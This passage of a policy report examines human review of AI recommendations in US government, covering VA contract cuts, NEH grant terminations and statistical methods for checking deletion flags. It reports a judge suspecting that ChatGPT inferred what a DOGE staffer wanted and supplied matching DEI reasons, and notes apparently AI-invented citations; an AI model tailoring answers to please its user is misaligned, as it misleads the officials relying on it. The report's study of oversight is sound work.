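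Lavingia said that he gave VA employees the list with the munchable contracts at the top, and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. He also said that staff corrected wrong contract values, which is plausible because they could look them up in a public database. But they could judge whether the VA needed a contract only if they knew the work or asked a hospital that depended on it.

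The VA described several rounds of review by its contracting experts and senior staff. But many employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. In a round of cuts before the tool existed, one employee had only a few hours to defend a contract. An internal email from that period limited each justification to 255 characters. It isn't known whether reviewers of the AI's list worked under the same limits.

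The available figures do not show how often staff overrode the tool. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all, and ProPublica found at least two dozen of these on the tool's list. The figures do not show that staff rejected the other flagged contracts, since many may still have been awaiting a decision. The VA had also announced 585 of the cancellations in the earlier round, on 3 March, two weeks before Lavingia arrived.

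That earlier round is a reason not to assume that staff caused every reversal. The VA had first planned to cancel more than 870 contracts and said that its experts could stop any cancellation they thought would harm veterans. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King said in a letter published by the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025) that VA leaders paused some cancellations after the list leaked and became public. They asked the department's inspector general to establish how much the experts had taken part.

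### Grant terminations at the humanities endowment

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholarship and museums, left a much fuller record because people who lost grants sued. Its staff reviewed the grants before the software did, rating awards made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A" according to whether they promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or other subjects that the new administration opposed.

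Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Fox put the 1,162 grants that staff had rated "N/A" through ChatGPT, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026). He asked whether each grant related "at all" to DEI and asked for an answer of fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and ChatGPT saw only a short description of each project. Fox combined its answers with the staff's ratings to produce a list of 1,057 supposed DEI grants, in effect using the software to overrule the staff.

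McMahon (2026), a federal judge in New York, described some of the results in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. ChatGPT flagged a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, with an explanation that only summarised the project and added "#DEI". It also flagged a plan to digitise old anatomy books with movable flaps, on the grounds that this promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox wanted and supplied reasons to match.

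Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, received the list with these reasons. He did not know that ChatGPT had written them, but he saw that some made no sense. On 1 April 2025 he emailed Fox to say that DOGE should spare projects whose stated reason showed no connection with DEI, while acknowledging that the decision was DOGE's. Cavanaugh later testified that he and Fox had rejected the recommendation.

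DOGE let NEH leaders propose some grants to save. The American Council of Learned Societies says they could propose only grants about the American Revolution or grants whose cancellation would reflect badly on the administration, and nothing related to DEI. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. Fox sent the termination letters under McDonald's name, and DOGE staff typed the signature.

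A more accurate model, or a reviewer who caught every false DEI label, might not have saved many more grants. Fox and Cavanaugh also reviewed about 400 grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had linked to DEI. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, the pair treated these grants as wasteful unless they fitted the administration's priorities.

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The government had argued that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. She replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", PBS reported. She based her ruling on discrimination and on who had made the decisions, not on how often ChatGPT was wrong.

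The lawsuit also revealed how DOGE had chosen which grants to end. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. After the judge ordered it to search again, it produced about 3,700 more, including records of the ChatGPT review. The letters to grant recipients had not mentioned ChatGPT either. Anyone who read only the letters would have thought the acting chairman had considered each grant and decided to end it.

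### Where staff could correct the software

Allegheny's screeners had evidence that didn't come from the score, experience of deciding without it, time to look and the power to act on what they found. The other cases suggest that the check can fail if even one of these is missing. Polish clerks met the unemployed person but had too little time. McDonald recognised bad reasons and objected to them, but DOGE could ignore him.

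Like Allegheny's screeners, HUD's reviewers could reverse any recommendation, and many presumably knew their programmes well. But the screeners could open a family's records and see what the tool had missed, while HUD's spreadsheet gave reviewers only the statutes that the software had used.

Staff who rarely override the computer may still be checking it properly, because the computer may rarely be wrong. Polish clerks changed just under 1 per cent of profiles. They could have corrected nearly all the errors if 1 per cent of profiles were wrong, but at most a tenth of them if 10 per cent were wrong. The share of errors that staff correct can't exceed the share of results they change divided by the share that are wrong. The stronger evidence of poor checking in Poland is that clerks lacked time and feared their supervisors.

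At the NEH, the grants saved came to less than 3 per cent of the number on the cancellation lists. The acting chairman had asked DOGE to spare many more, but an override rate includes only the objections that succeed. The low figure therefore does not show that the agency's leaders approved the list without reading it.

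## Ways of checking thousands of recommendations

Staff who review a long list of flags will miss some of the wrong ones. A short formula estimates how many mistaken deletions they will approve:

wrong repeals = flags × wrong-flag rate × (1 − catch rate)

If software flags 100,000 rules for repeal and 5 per cent of the flags are wrong, staff who catch 60 per cent of the 5,000 errors will miss 2,000. Public comments or a court may still stop some of those mistaken repeals.

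These two rates are only illustrations. The tests of statutory search suggested that 3 to 14 per cent of flags might be wrong, depending on how many of an agency's sections a statute requires. The aircraft experiment gave rough catch rates of 69 per cent for cadets and 34 per cent for the public. Combining these figures leaves between 930 and 9,240 wrong repeals. An agency that wants a narrower range will have to measure both rates on its own flags.

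A second reader who caught 60 per cent of what the first one missed would cut the 2,000 wrong repeals to 800. Real readers do less well because they tend to miss the same things. For example, half of the 5,000 wrong flags might be easy to catch, like a misquoted statute, and half hard, like a statute missing from the spreadsheet. If each reader catches 90 per cent of the easy ones and 30 per cent of the hard ones, the average is still 60 per cent. The first reader misses 250 easy errors and 1,750 hard ones. The second reduces those to 25 and 1,225, so 1,250 wrong repeals go forward instead of 800, and nearly all of them are hard to catch.

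### Judging before seeing the recommendation

An agency can hide the software's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own. She receives the section, looks for a statute that requires it and enters YES or NO. She then opens the recommendation, and if it differs from her answer, she looks again before deciding. In the Spanish experiment with witness statements, wrong advice misled people more when they saw it before forming a view.

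The European Union's AI Act takes a weaker approach, requiring providers of high-risk systems to help the people overseeing those systems "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier object that this does too little about two other causes of the bias, the system's design and the conditions in which people use it. Hiding the AI's answer changes the design, so it doesn't depend on officials remembering a warning.

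Reviewing sections without seeing the software's recommendations takes a lot of time, because the reviewer can't start from the software's reason and has to do something close to the full two-hour check for every "not required" flag. This method also fails if every row in her spreadsheet is a deletion flag, since she then knows the recommendation before she opens the spreadsheet. The agency has to mix in sections that the software would keep.

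Hiding the software's answer also doesn't give officials information they lack. In the invented example of HUD's notice rule, an official who had never heard of the later housing statute would enter NO herself, then feel more confident when she saw that the software's answer was also NO.

### Two readers and how far they agree

Under double review, two officials judge each flag without seeing each other's answers, and a third settles their disagreements. This doubles the reading time but lets the agency measure how often its reviewers agree.

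The best evidence comes from lawsuits, where each side has to hand over documents that the other has requested. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed a test by the law firm Redgrave on 45,004 documents about the opioid industry. A team of contract lawyers had judged whether each document fitted the request, and a subject expert had independently judged a random sample of 1,000. The lawyers rejected 34 per cent of the documents that the expert accepted, and 61 per cent of the documents they accepted were rejected by the expert.

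Overlap, a common measure of agreement, is the number of documents that both readers marked responsive divided by the number that at least one marked responsive. In this trial it was 32 per cent. Earlier studies of professional reviewers found overlaps of between 16 and 35 per cent. Even an archivist who judged the same records twice had an overlap of only 60 to 81 per cent between the two rounds.

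Cormack and Grossman caution that disagreement does not make either review unreasonable, since whether a document fits a request is often a matter of opinion. There should usually be less room for opinion about whether a statute requires a section, but an agency that finds low overlap between two reviewers should still check that they understand "required" the same way before concluding that one is careless.

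Comparing two readers' answers can also give an estimate of the errors both missed. In the example above, each reader finds 3,000 wrong flags, and 2,250 of these are the same, so the second reader has found 75 per cent of the wrong flags that the first reader found. If she finds 75 per cent of all wrong flags, her 3,000 imply a total of 4,000. The readers have found 3,750 between them, which seems to leave only 250.

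The actual number left is 1,250, higher than the estimate, because the flags that one reader catches are mostly easy ones that the other catches too. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) describes a more elaborate estimate of this kind, which did well in simulated document reviews. An agency using the simple version should treat the result as a minimum.

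### Planting known errors

Airports test staff who look for something rare. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) displays fictional guns and explosives on X-ray images of real bags, according to a government audit quoted by HSToday. The system runs during normal operations and records whether the screener identifies the threat, according to *Airport Passenger Screening*.

An agency could do the same with flags. A senior lawyer could pick 50 sections that she knows a statute requires, write a plausible "not required" flag for each and mix them into the list. If reviewers reverse 30 of the 50, their catch rate is 60 per cent. With so few planted errors, the true rate could reasonably be from 46 to 72 per cent. Planting 200 would narrow that range to 53 to 67 per cent, but reviewers would then spend up to 400 hours on flags that the agency never meant to act on.

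Planting errors among the recommendations is probably the cheapest way to get the advance evidence of effective oversight that Green wants. Reviewers might also pay closer attention if they knew that some flags were deliberately wrong. The agency should then keep planting errors in later batches, because the measured rate at which reviewers catch errors may not hold once the planting stops.

The test is reliable only if the planted errors resemble real ones. A lawyer can easily misquote a statute on purpose, but she can't plant an error that involves a court settlement she has forgotten. The agency should therefore use real mistakes from earlier batches where it can. It also has to remove every planted flag before anyone drafts a rule, or the test could cause a wrongful repeal.

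An agency also has to collect the results in one place. The Government Accountability Office (GAO 2016) found that airports had not sent all their results to TSA's national database as required, because of incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploading. An agency that left each office to keep its own scores could likewise have trouble spotting a weak group of reviewers.

### Sorting flags and writing down reasons

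To reserve full legal review for the flags that could do serious harm, an agency first has to identify them. Two officials who know the programme could each spend three minutes on a flagged section and decide whether deleting it might affect someone's safety, home, income or legal rights. If either says yes, the flag gets the full review. Screening 1,000 flags this way takes 100 hours of staff time.

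Staff should decide whether a flag is minor without seeing the software's reason for it, because that reason could mislead them about the stakes. They may still misjudge some sections, so the agency also has to check some of the flags they call minor.

People should review some flags whatever the stakes. In *James v. Cerebras*, a 2026 lawsuit, the parties agreed to identify the types of document that their AI couldn't handle well, such as images and spreadsheets, and to say how they would review those instead (eDiscovery Today, *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More*, 2026). For regulations, the obvious candidates for human review are flags that a section's costs outweigh its benefits, since the software has rarely had evidence of either.

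Requiring reviewers to write a reason for every decision, including every deletion, would correct the imbalance in HUD's spreadsheet. At ten minutes per flag, 1,000 flags would take 167 hours. Written reasons let a supervisor or later reader check the work, but it is uncertain how much having to write them makes reviewers more accurate.

The value of a reviewer's written explanation depends largely on what the agency's form asks for. If it asks only for a reason, she can paste in the software's explanation in a few seconds or have a chatbot reword it. An entry is harder to fake if it must name the statutes she searched beyond those on the screen and the person she consulted in the programme office, and report what that person said. The form should also ask separately whether a statute requires the section and whether the agency should keep it even if none does, so that reviewers can defend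 a useful rule without disputing a correct legal finding.

### What a random sample can show

An agency can estimate what share of the AI's flags are wrong without checking every one. It has experts thoroughly examine a random sample and counts the mistakes. If 50 of 1,000 sampled flags are wrong, the estimate is 5 per cent.

A different sample of 1,000 flags would probably have given a slightly different count, so statisticians report a range. The 95 per cent interval is about 3.8 to 6.5 per cent. If the agency repeated the sampling many times, about 95 in every 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. On a list of 100,000 flags, this interval means about 3,800 to 6,500 wrong flags.

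An agency that checks 299 randomly chosen flags and finds none wrong can say with 95 per cent confidence that less than 1 per cent of the flags on the list are wrong, though it can't rule out errors altogether. If 1 per cent were wrong, a sample of that size would have just under a 5 per cent chance of containing no errors (0.99^299). The same sample size works for a list of 10,000 or 100,000, and about 260 flags are enough for a list of 1,000.

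This calculation assumes that the experts notice every error in the sample. If they catch only 60 per cent, finding no errors in a sample of 299 supports the conclusion that the error rate is below about 1.7 per cent. People checking a sample therefore need more time than ordinary reviewers, and they shouldn't see what those reviewers decided.

A manager can also get a misleading result by accident, by checking batches until one has no errors. Suppose 2 per cent of flags are wrong and the manager checks 50 at a time. Each batch has a 36 per cent chance of having no errors, so the chance of finding at least one such batch in five is 90 per cent.

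In *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021), Lewis, Yang and Frieder found the same fault in a rule that lawyers widely use, to stop reviewing documents the first time the estimated result passes the target. In their simplest example, with a target of half the relevant documents and a test sample of ten, the review stops on average after finding only about 45 per cent. The bias shrinks as the sample grows. They propose rules that correct for it, but an agency can avoid most of the problem by fixing its sample size in advance and checking the sample only once.

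To look for missed problems, the agency samples the sections that the software didn't flag. Suppose the software flags 1,000 of 10,000 sections, 950 of them correctly. Experts apply the software's criteria to a random 300 of the other 9,000 and find three that it should have flagged. That suggests the software missed about 90 sections in all, and caught about 91 per cent of those it should have flagged (its recall).

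Three is too few for a precise estimate, however. The interval runs from about 30 to 260 missed problems, so recall could be anywhere from 78 to 97 per cent. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) makes this criticism of document reviews in lawsuits. A sample of 385 gives a margin of error of five percentage points for a simple proportion, and 2,400 gives two points, but the margin for recall is several times larger because it depends on the few relevant items in the sample. Such a sample might reveal a major failure, but it can't guarantee that the review succeeded.

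*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains that rarer problems require larger samples. To estimate recall to within five percentage points, an agency would need a random sample containing roughly 385 sections with problems. It would have to read about 3,850 sections if one in ten has a problem, but if only one in a hundred does, it would have to read 38,500, far more than this agency has.

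### How litigants check their software

Lawyers have used software to sort documents for more than a decade and have worked out most of these steps in practice. *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, contains one of the most detailed procedures. When a party thought it had found substantially all the responsive documents, it had to test a sample of 3,000 documents. The table shows where the sample came from when the party had used software.

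| Documents in the lawsuit | Number drawn at random | Closest equivalent in a review of regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 500 | Flags that staff accepted |
| Marked non-responsive by a person | 500 | Flags that staff rejected |
| Excluded by software, so that nobody read them | 2,000 | Sections the software did not flag |

The party mixed all 3,000 together and removed any sign of where each came from or how anyone had judged it. A lawyer who knew the case then judged them again. The court wanted this second review to be blind, but it let the party choose a lawyer who had worked on the original review.

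The results gave an estimate of recall. For example, if a party marked 10,000 documents responsive and the lawyer agreed with 450 of the 500 drawn from them, about 9,000 were correct finds. If people rejected 20,000 documents and 25 of the 500 drawn were responsive, they wrongly rejected about 1,000. If software excluded 70,000 and 40 of the 2,000 drawn were responsive, about 1,400 more responsive documents went unread. Recall is then 9,000 out of an estimated 11,400 responsive documents, or 79 per cent.

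The court considered 70 to 80 per cent consistent with a good review but did not treat it as decisive. It also considered whether the missed documents were important or merely repeated what the party had already produced. The other side received the results and any responsive documents the test had found. If the review had missed too many, the party had to continue it and might have to repeat the test. Maura Grossman, a court-appointed expert who later co-wrote the analysis of the opioid documents, settled disputes.

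The same test applied to reviews that people had done entirely by hand, as did a similar one in *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia. There the party tested 300 documents it had marked responsive, then drew up to 2,500 from the rest, aiming to reduce the margin of error on recall to three percentage points. An agency could likewise test its staff's decisions along with the software's, since a mistake harms the public whoever made it.

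Agencies shouldn't copy the pass mark, because litigants worry most about missing a document, and an irrelevant one usually does little harm. In the Redgrave trial, an AI tool found 88 per cent of the responsive documents, but the expert thought that fewer than three in ten of the documents it selected were responsive. A deletion list with that record would be useless. An agency should put most of its effort into checking the flags that staff accepted, which make up only a sixth of the sample in the chicken case.

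The same trial suggests that human checks can make a result much less complete. Cormack and Grossman calculate that an older sorting tool, used alone, put forward 97 per cent of the documents that the expert considered responsive. After the contract lawyers removed the documents they thought irrelevant, 64 per cent of the responsive ones were left. The lawyers also removed a great many documents that were in fact irrelevant by the expert's standard.

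Litigants still argue about how much of this the other side may see. In the first week of July 2026, one California federal court gave three different answers. *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026) describes *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, the first federal decision to accept a generative AI tool's final judgement on which documents are responsive. People checked samples from each category. The plaintiffs wanted the tool's error rates, an estimate of what it had missed and the number of people checking it. The court refused because they had not shown a specific fault in the documents LinkedIn had produced.

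A day later, in a case against Uber, another judge ordered the company to hand over a random sample of 300 documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive when training their software. The Federal Trade Commission suspected that Uber was defining responsiveness too narrowly. The judge wrote that there was "no real way to answer that question without data", according to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026). He declined to raise the recall target from 75 to 85 per cent because the deadline was only 11 days away.

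In the third case, *James v. Cerebras*, the parties agreed the terms themselves. They had to disclose every prompt and report any change within three business days. They also agreed to test the documents that the AI excluded, using a sample large enough for a two-point margin of error, and expected no more than 3 per cent of those documents to be responsive.

Lawyers call that last figure elusion. It can be low even when the software has missed many responsive documents, if it excluded a great many overall. If a party finds 2,700 responsive documents and 3 per cent of the 90,000 it excluded are also responsive, it has missed as many as it found. Sidley reports that the two sides in a 2024 case against OpenAI disputed whether to measure elusion or recall. For an agency with thousands of unflagged sections, recall is less misleading, although its margin of error is wide.

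Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* suggests that the right to see such measures may depend on having an agreed protocol. An agency would do well to publish its own protocol before the review starts, because people affected by a repeal usually don't know enough about the review to identify a specific fault and, unlike litigants, had no chance to negotiate its terms.

### Asking a second model

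A second language model could check 100,000 flags much faster than people could. If two models were each wrong on about 8 per cent of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on only about 6 questions in 1,000. An agency might then be tempted to skip human review whenever the two models agreed.

Different AI models tend to make related mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two AI-written answers. Versions of GPT, Claude and Grok were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time on one set of questions. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated.

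With that correlation, two models that are each wrong 8 per cent of the time would both be wrong on about 48 questions in 1,000. The second model would expose only 32 of the first one's 80 mistakes. Hossain and colleagues also calculate how many independent judges a group is worth:

effective judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For these three models, that is 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4. The figure measures how much independent information their votes contain, but doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The majority was right 93 per cent of the time, barely better than one model alone. Adding weaker models whose errors were less closely related increased the independent information but made the majority vote slightly less accurate.

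Buying the second model from a different company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen at random. The errors of more accurate models coincided more often, even when the models came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors also correlated with those of a different kind of AI judge.

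None of these studies concerned federal law, so the correlation for deletion flags could be higher or lower. It would surely be high if both models received the same incomplete list of statutes. The second model would be more useful with a different task, such as searching the whole U.S. Code, without seeing the first model's reason, for any provision that might require the section. A reviewer can read those provisions in a few minutes. In the invented HUD example, this search could show the official the later housing statute. If the second model found nothing, the flag would still need its normal review.

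### The one disastrous repeal

All these rates are averages, so they don't show how serious each error is. Two lists of 1,000 flags could each contain one wrong deletion, an error rate of 0.1 per cent, even if one deletion removes a dead cross-reference and the other removes a requirement to fit gas alarms.

Cameron (2026), in *Legalweek's GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, was troubled when the judge in a mock hearing accepted AI document review because of its recall and precision. The same complaint is stronger for regulations, because a random sample of 100 flags from a list of 1,000 has only a one-in-ten chance of including the gas alarms. Even if a sample of 260 contained no errors, several flags elsewhere on the list could still be wrong.

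Sampling therefore can't protect people from a rare disaster, though an agency can use it to judge whether its review is working well enough to continue. To prevent a disaster, officials have to examine every section that could plausibly cause one. This is the reason to sort sections by stakes and to treat doubtful ones as high-stakes. The agency can also limit the damage by using ordinary notice and comment for high-stakes sections and repealing a few at a time, so that it has a chance to notice problems.

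Harmful errors can still remain among sections that nobody thought important. If there are three among 600 flags sorted as minor, a random sample of 200 has about a 70 per cent chance of including at least one. The agency should treat finding even one as evidence that its sorting has failed, even if the average result looks good. An agency unwilling to accept the remaining risk has to read all 600.

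### A worked proposal for 1,000 flags

The following protocol combines these methods. It is a proposal, not an established procedure, and it uses the earlier rough estimates of ten minutes for a simple citation and two hours for a "not required" flag. It assumes that 200 of the 1,000 flags are serious, 300 are ordinary legal questions and 500 are mechanical, such as references to repealed statutes.

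Eight reviewers, at least half of them lawyers, do the work with a senior lawyer who runs the tests. Two reviewers who know the programmes first sort the flags, looking at every one. The senior lawyer then mixes 50 planted errors and 100 unflagged sections into the ordinary group. The unflagged sections keep reviewers from knowing whether the software flagged a given row, and they provide a small check for problems the software missed.

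| Task | Items | Minutes per item | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare planted errors | 50 | 30 | 25 |
| Sort the flags (two people) | 1,000 | 3 each | 100 |
| Review serious flags (two readers) | 200 | 120 each | 800 |
| Review ordinary flags (one reader) | 300 | 120 | 600 |
| Review mechanical flags (one reader) | 500 | 10 | 83 |
| Review planted errors | 50 | 120 | 100 |
| Review unflagged sections | 100 | 120 | 200 |
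| Settle disagreements | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Recheck accepted ordinary deletions | 100 | 120 | 200 |
| Recheck accepted mechanical deletions | 200 | 10 | 33 |
| Total | | | About 2,200 |

This comes to about 1.5 staff-years, roughly twice the work of reading the same flags once. If each person spent 30 hours a week on it, they would finish in just over eight weeks.

Readers of the serious and ordinary flags record their own answer before they see the software's. They then see any provisions a second model found, and give written reasons whichever way they decide. A section with a serious flag stays in force unless both readers and the programme office agree to delete it. Any deletion then goes through notice and comment.

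For the rechecks, the senior lawyer draws accepted deletions at random and gives each to someone who hasn't seen it before and doesn't know what the first reader decided. A wrong deletion counts as an error even if the first reader can make a respectable argument for it. The Board of Veterans' Appeals made the mistake of counting only undebatable errors. A third lawyer decides disputed cases.

The agency fixes three rules for stopping before anyone opens the spreadsheet:

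- If reviewers catch fewer than 40 of the 50 planted errors, the agency halts the batch, finds out what they missed and repeats the review. Even at 40, the true catch rate could be as low as 67 per cent.
- If the recheck of 100 ordinary deletions finds a single error, a second reader reviews all the others in that group.
- If the recheck of 200 mechanical deletions finds one that would remove a real duty or protection, the whole mechanical group gets the ordinary review.

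The second rule is deliberately strict. Suppose staff accept about 280 of the 300 ordinary flags. If the recheck finds nothing wrong, the agency can be 95 per cent confident that the group contains no more than six errors, because a group with seven or more would pass less than 5 per cent of the time. Even a group with only three errors would fail about three times in four.

An agency should therefore expect groups to fail the recheck quite often. If one in ten of the 300 flags were wrong and reviewers caught 80 per cent of the errors, six would remain and the group would fail 93 per cent of the time. The second reading would add 360 hours. Together with the recheck, that is nearly as much work as giving every ordinary flag two readers from the start, which would be simpler. The recheck saves time only if the software is rarely wrong or the reviewers are very good, and the agency should be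 able to tell from the first batch whether either is true.

The senior lawyer also needs the power to halt a batch, and shouldn't report to the office that wants the deletions. Otherwise that office could ignore her, as DOGE ignored the humanities endowment's acting chairman.

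## What courts and rules require of the human decision

An agency that ran none of these tests could still win in court. A judge hearing a challenge to a repeal examines the agency's published explanation and the documents behind it, and doesn't normally ask how the reviewers worked or what share of errors they caught. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court must set a repeal aside if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", if it conflicts with a statute or the Constitution, or if the agency skipped a required procedure.

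### What the agency has to explain

The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal road safety agency had repealed a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. It had learned that manufacturers planned to comply mostly with belts that owners could detach, and it doubted that those would save many lives. The Supreme Court held that a repeal faces the same test as a new rule, and that this one failed. The agency could have addressed its doubts about detachable belts by requiring airbags, but it had never discussed doing so.

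The Court also said that an agency usually acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors Congress didn't want it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts the evidence, or gives an explanation too implausible to attribute to expertise. HUD's spreadsheet made it easy to ignore an important part of the problem, because it discouraged reviewers from asking for substantive revision, an alternative that a court may expect the agency to have considered.

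In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled on how an agency must justify a change in policy. The broadcasting regulator had begun to treat even isolated swear words as indecent, after years of leniency. The Court held that an agency must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy, which the statute must allow. The agency doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. But it must explain the change in more detail if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have come to rely heavily on the old policy.

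HUD therefore wouldn't have to convince a judge that tenants are better off without the invented rule on inspection notices. But if it had adopted the rule because inspectors kept arriving at empty flats, it would have to explain why that no longer mattered. SweetREX worked from statutes, not the agency's original reasons, so an official who relied on the spreadsheet might not know the agency had made a finding it needed to address.

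The third case, *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), is the closest to flagging a rule as unlawful. The department had ended DACA, a programme that gave work permission and protection from deportation to about 700,000 people who had come to the country as children, after the Attorney General advised that it was illegal. The Supreme Court did not decide whether he was right. It held that the department should have considered keeping the protection from deportation without the other benefits, and should have weighed how much people had come to rely on the programme. It also refused to consider reasons that a later secretary gave nine months after the department's decision.

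DACA was a policy set out in a memorandum, but courts apply the same test to rules. An agency that accepts a finding of "unlawful" may still have choices to make about what to remove and how quickly, and it has to make them before it acts. If HUD's lawyers don't look closely at a flag until someone sues, they can't defend the repeal with reasons they think of then, though HUD can start again with a new decision.

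The agency's answers to public comments are part of its explanation too. It doesn't have to answer every comment, but if a tenants' lawyer points to a statute that requires the section and HUD doesn't respond, a court could easily reject the repeal for that reason.

### Whether it matters who did the thinking

A language model can write about alternatives, reliance and comments as readily as a lawyer can. The Supreme Court addressed who must do the thinking in *Morgan v. United States* (1936). Market firms at the Kansas City stockyards had complained that the Secretary of Agriculture set their maximum fees without hearing or reading the evidence. The Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the official must consider the evidence personally, although assistants may collect, sift and analyse it.

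By the time the dispute returned to the Court as *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the firms' lawyers had questioned the Secretary at length about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. The Court said this should never have happened, because an official's mental processes should be no more open to probing than a judge's. Courts also presume that officials did their jobs properly unless clear evidence shows otherwise. But in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Court allowed such questioning after "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior", or where an agency had left no explanation to review.

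Together, these cases create a duty that is hard to enforce. The official who signs a repeal has to consider it, but a challenger usually can't ask whether the official did. The 1936 case concerned a formal hearing on fees. Ordinary rulemaking has no such hearing, so the duty may be weaker for an official repealing a housing rule. An agency could also argue that software is one more assistant that sifts the evidence.

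Jordan Ascher and John Lewis, lawyers at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, think the law still sets a minimum. The Act lets an agency issue a rule only after "consideration" of what the public has submitted. Ascher and Lewis note in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, has warned agencies against depending on "severely skewed staff summaries" of comments. An AI summary could be skewed in the same way. They read DOGE's plan as allowing 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated proposal, and about a hundredth of a second per comment. DOGE's units are too unclear to be sure of either figure, but an agency working at anything like that speed would have trouble claiming that it had considered the comments.

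Ascher and Lewis's other main argument draws on cases about computer models, such as those that predict pollution. Courts require an agency to explain a model's assumptions and defend its methods, and the D.C. Circuit has insisted that "ultimate responsibility for the policy decision remains with the agency rather than the computer". Ascher and Lewis infer that an agency relying on a language model must explain how it chose, prompted and tested the model.

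That seems right when the agency relies on the model's output as evidence. If HUD repealed a section because software had estimated that its costs outweighed its benefits, HUD would need to defend the estimate. It is less clear when the software only flagged the section. If HUD's explanation rests on the wording of a statute, a judge can read the statute without knowing how HUD came to look at the section.

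Jones and Ünel think a judge is unlikely to examine how an agency used AI if the final rule is well reasoned on its face, unless something else suggests that the agency relied on AI too heavily. They add that agencies already fall well short of the ideal, since they often settle most of a rule before inviting comments and hire contractors to read them. Ascher and Lewis may be right about what the Act demands, but the later *Morgan* case makes Jones and Ünel's prediction more convincing for an ordinary repeal with no leaked records.

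A challenger might instead claim that the agency made up its mind in advance. An official can be disqualified for having an "unalterably closed mind", and Ascher and Lewis suggest that software told to find rules to delete may be unable to change its conclusion when a commenter makes a good point. They know of no case where anyone has met this standard. HUD's default of eliminating rules would be some evidence of a closed mind, but HUD could reply that its staff were free to overrule every recommendation.

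### How a rubber-stamped repeal could survive or fail

Suppose an official spends two minutes agreeing to delete a hypothetical HUD requirement that landlords keep copies of inspection notices for seven years. Software then drafts four pages of reasons: no statute requires the copies, storing them costs money, a three-year limit would save too little to be worth enforcing, and few people depend on the older copies. Two people comment, and the software drafts a sensible reply to each. A judge would find an alternative, a discussion of reliance and answers to the comments, and would probably uphold the repeal, even if nobody at HUD had thought about a three-year limit before it appeared in the draft.

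The repeal of the notice requirement would come with equally fluent reasons, but in the earlier example a later statute requires HUD to set a notice period. A challenger would only have to cite that statute. Since *Loper Bright*, judges decide what a statute means without deferring to the agency, so the repeal would fail however long HUD's staff had spent on it. Courts can correct a wrong flag when a statute contradicts it, but somebody has to find the statute and sue, and judges often refuse to hear an objection that nobody raised during the comment period.

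Careless factual claims can also weaken an agency's decision. In *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered new conditions for the department's grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. The department wanted grant recipients to teach "body literacy" and cited studies in its notices to support this. According to a declaration filed by the challengers, five of the seven cited articles could not be found as cited. Two seemed to be invented, and three had titles similar to articles in other journals. The judge called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

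In August 2026 the judge temporarily blocked the new policy because it was probably arbitrary. The citations were one of his reasons. He also found the conditions vague and poorly explained, and he criticised the department for ignoring evidence that teaching only abstinence doesn't work. The case concerned grants rather than a rule, and he made no finding about whether anyone had used AI. But it shows a court applying the *State Farm* test to a mistake that a reviewer could have caught by looking up seven articles.

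A missed comment could cause similar trouble. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposal, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). The Department of Transportation also uses AI to categorize comments and detect their sentiment. A letter naming an overlooked statute would get the same "opposes" label as thousands of letters that only express annoyance. If staff used the labels to decide what to read, they might miss that letter, and the agency might issue the final rule without answering it.

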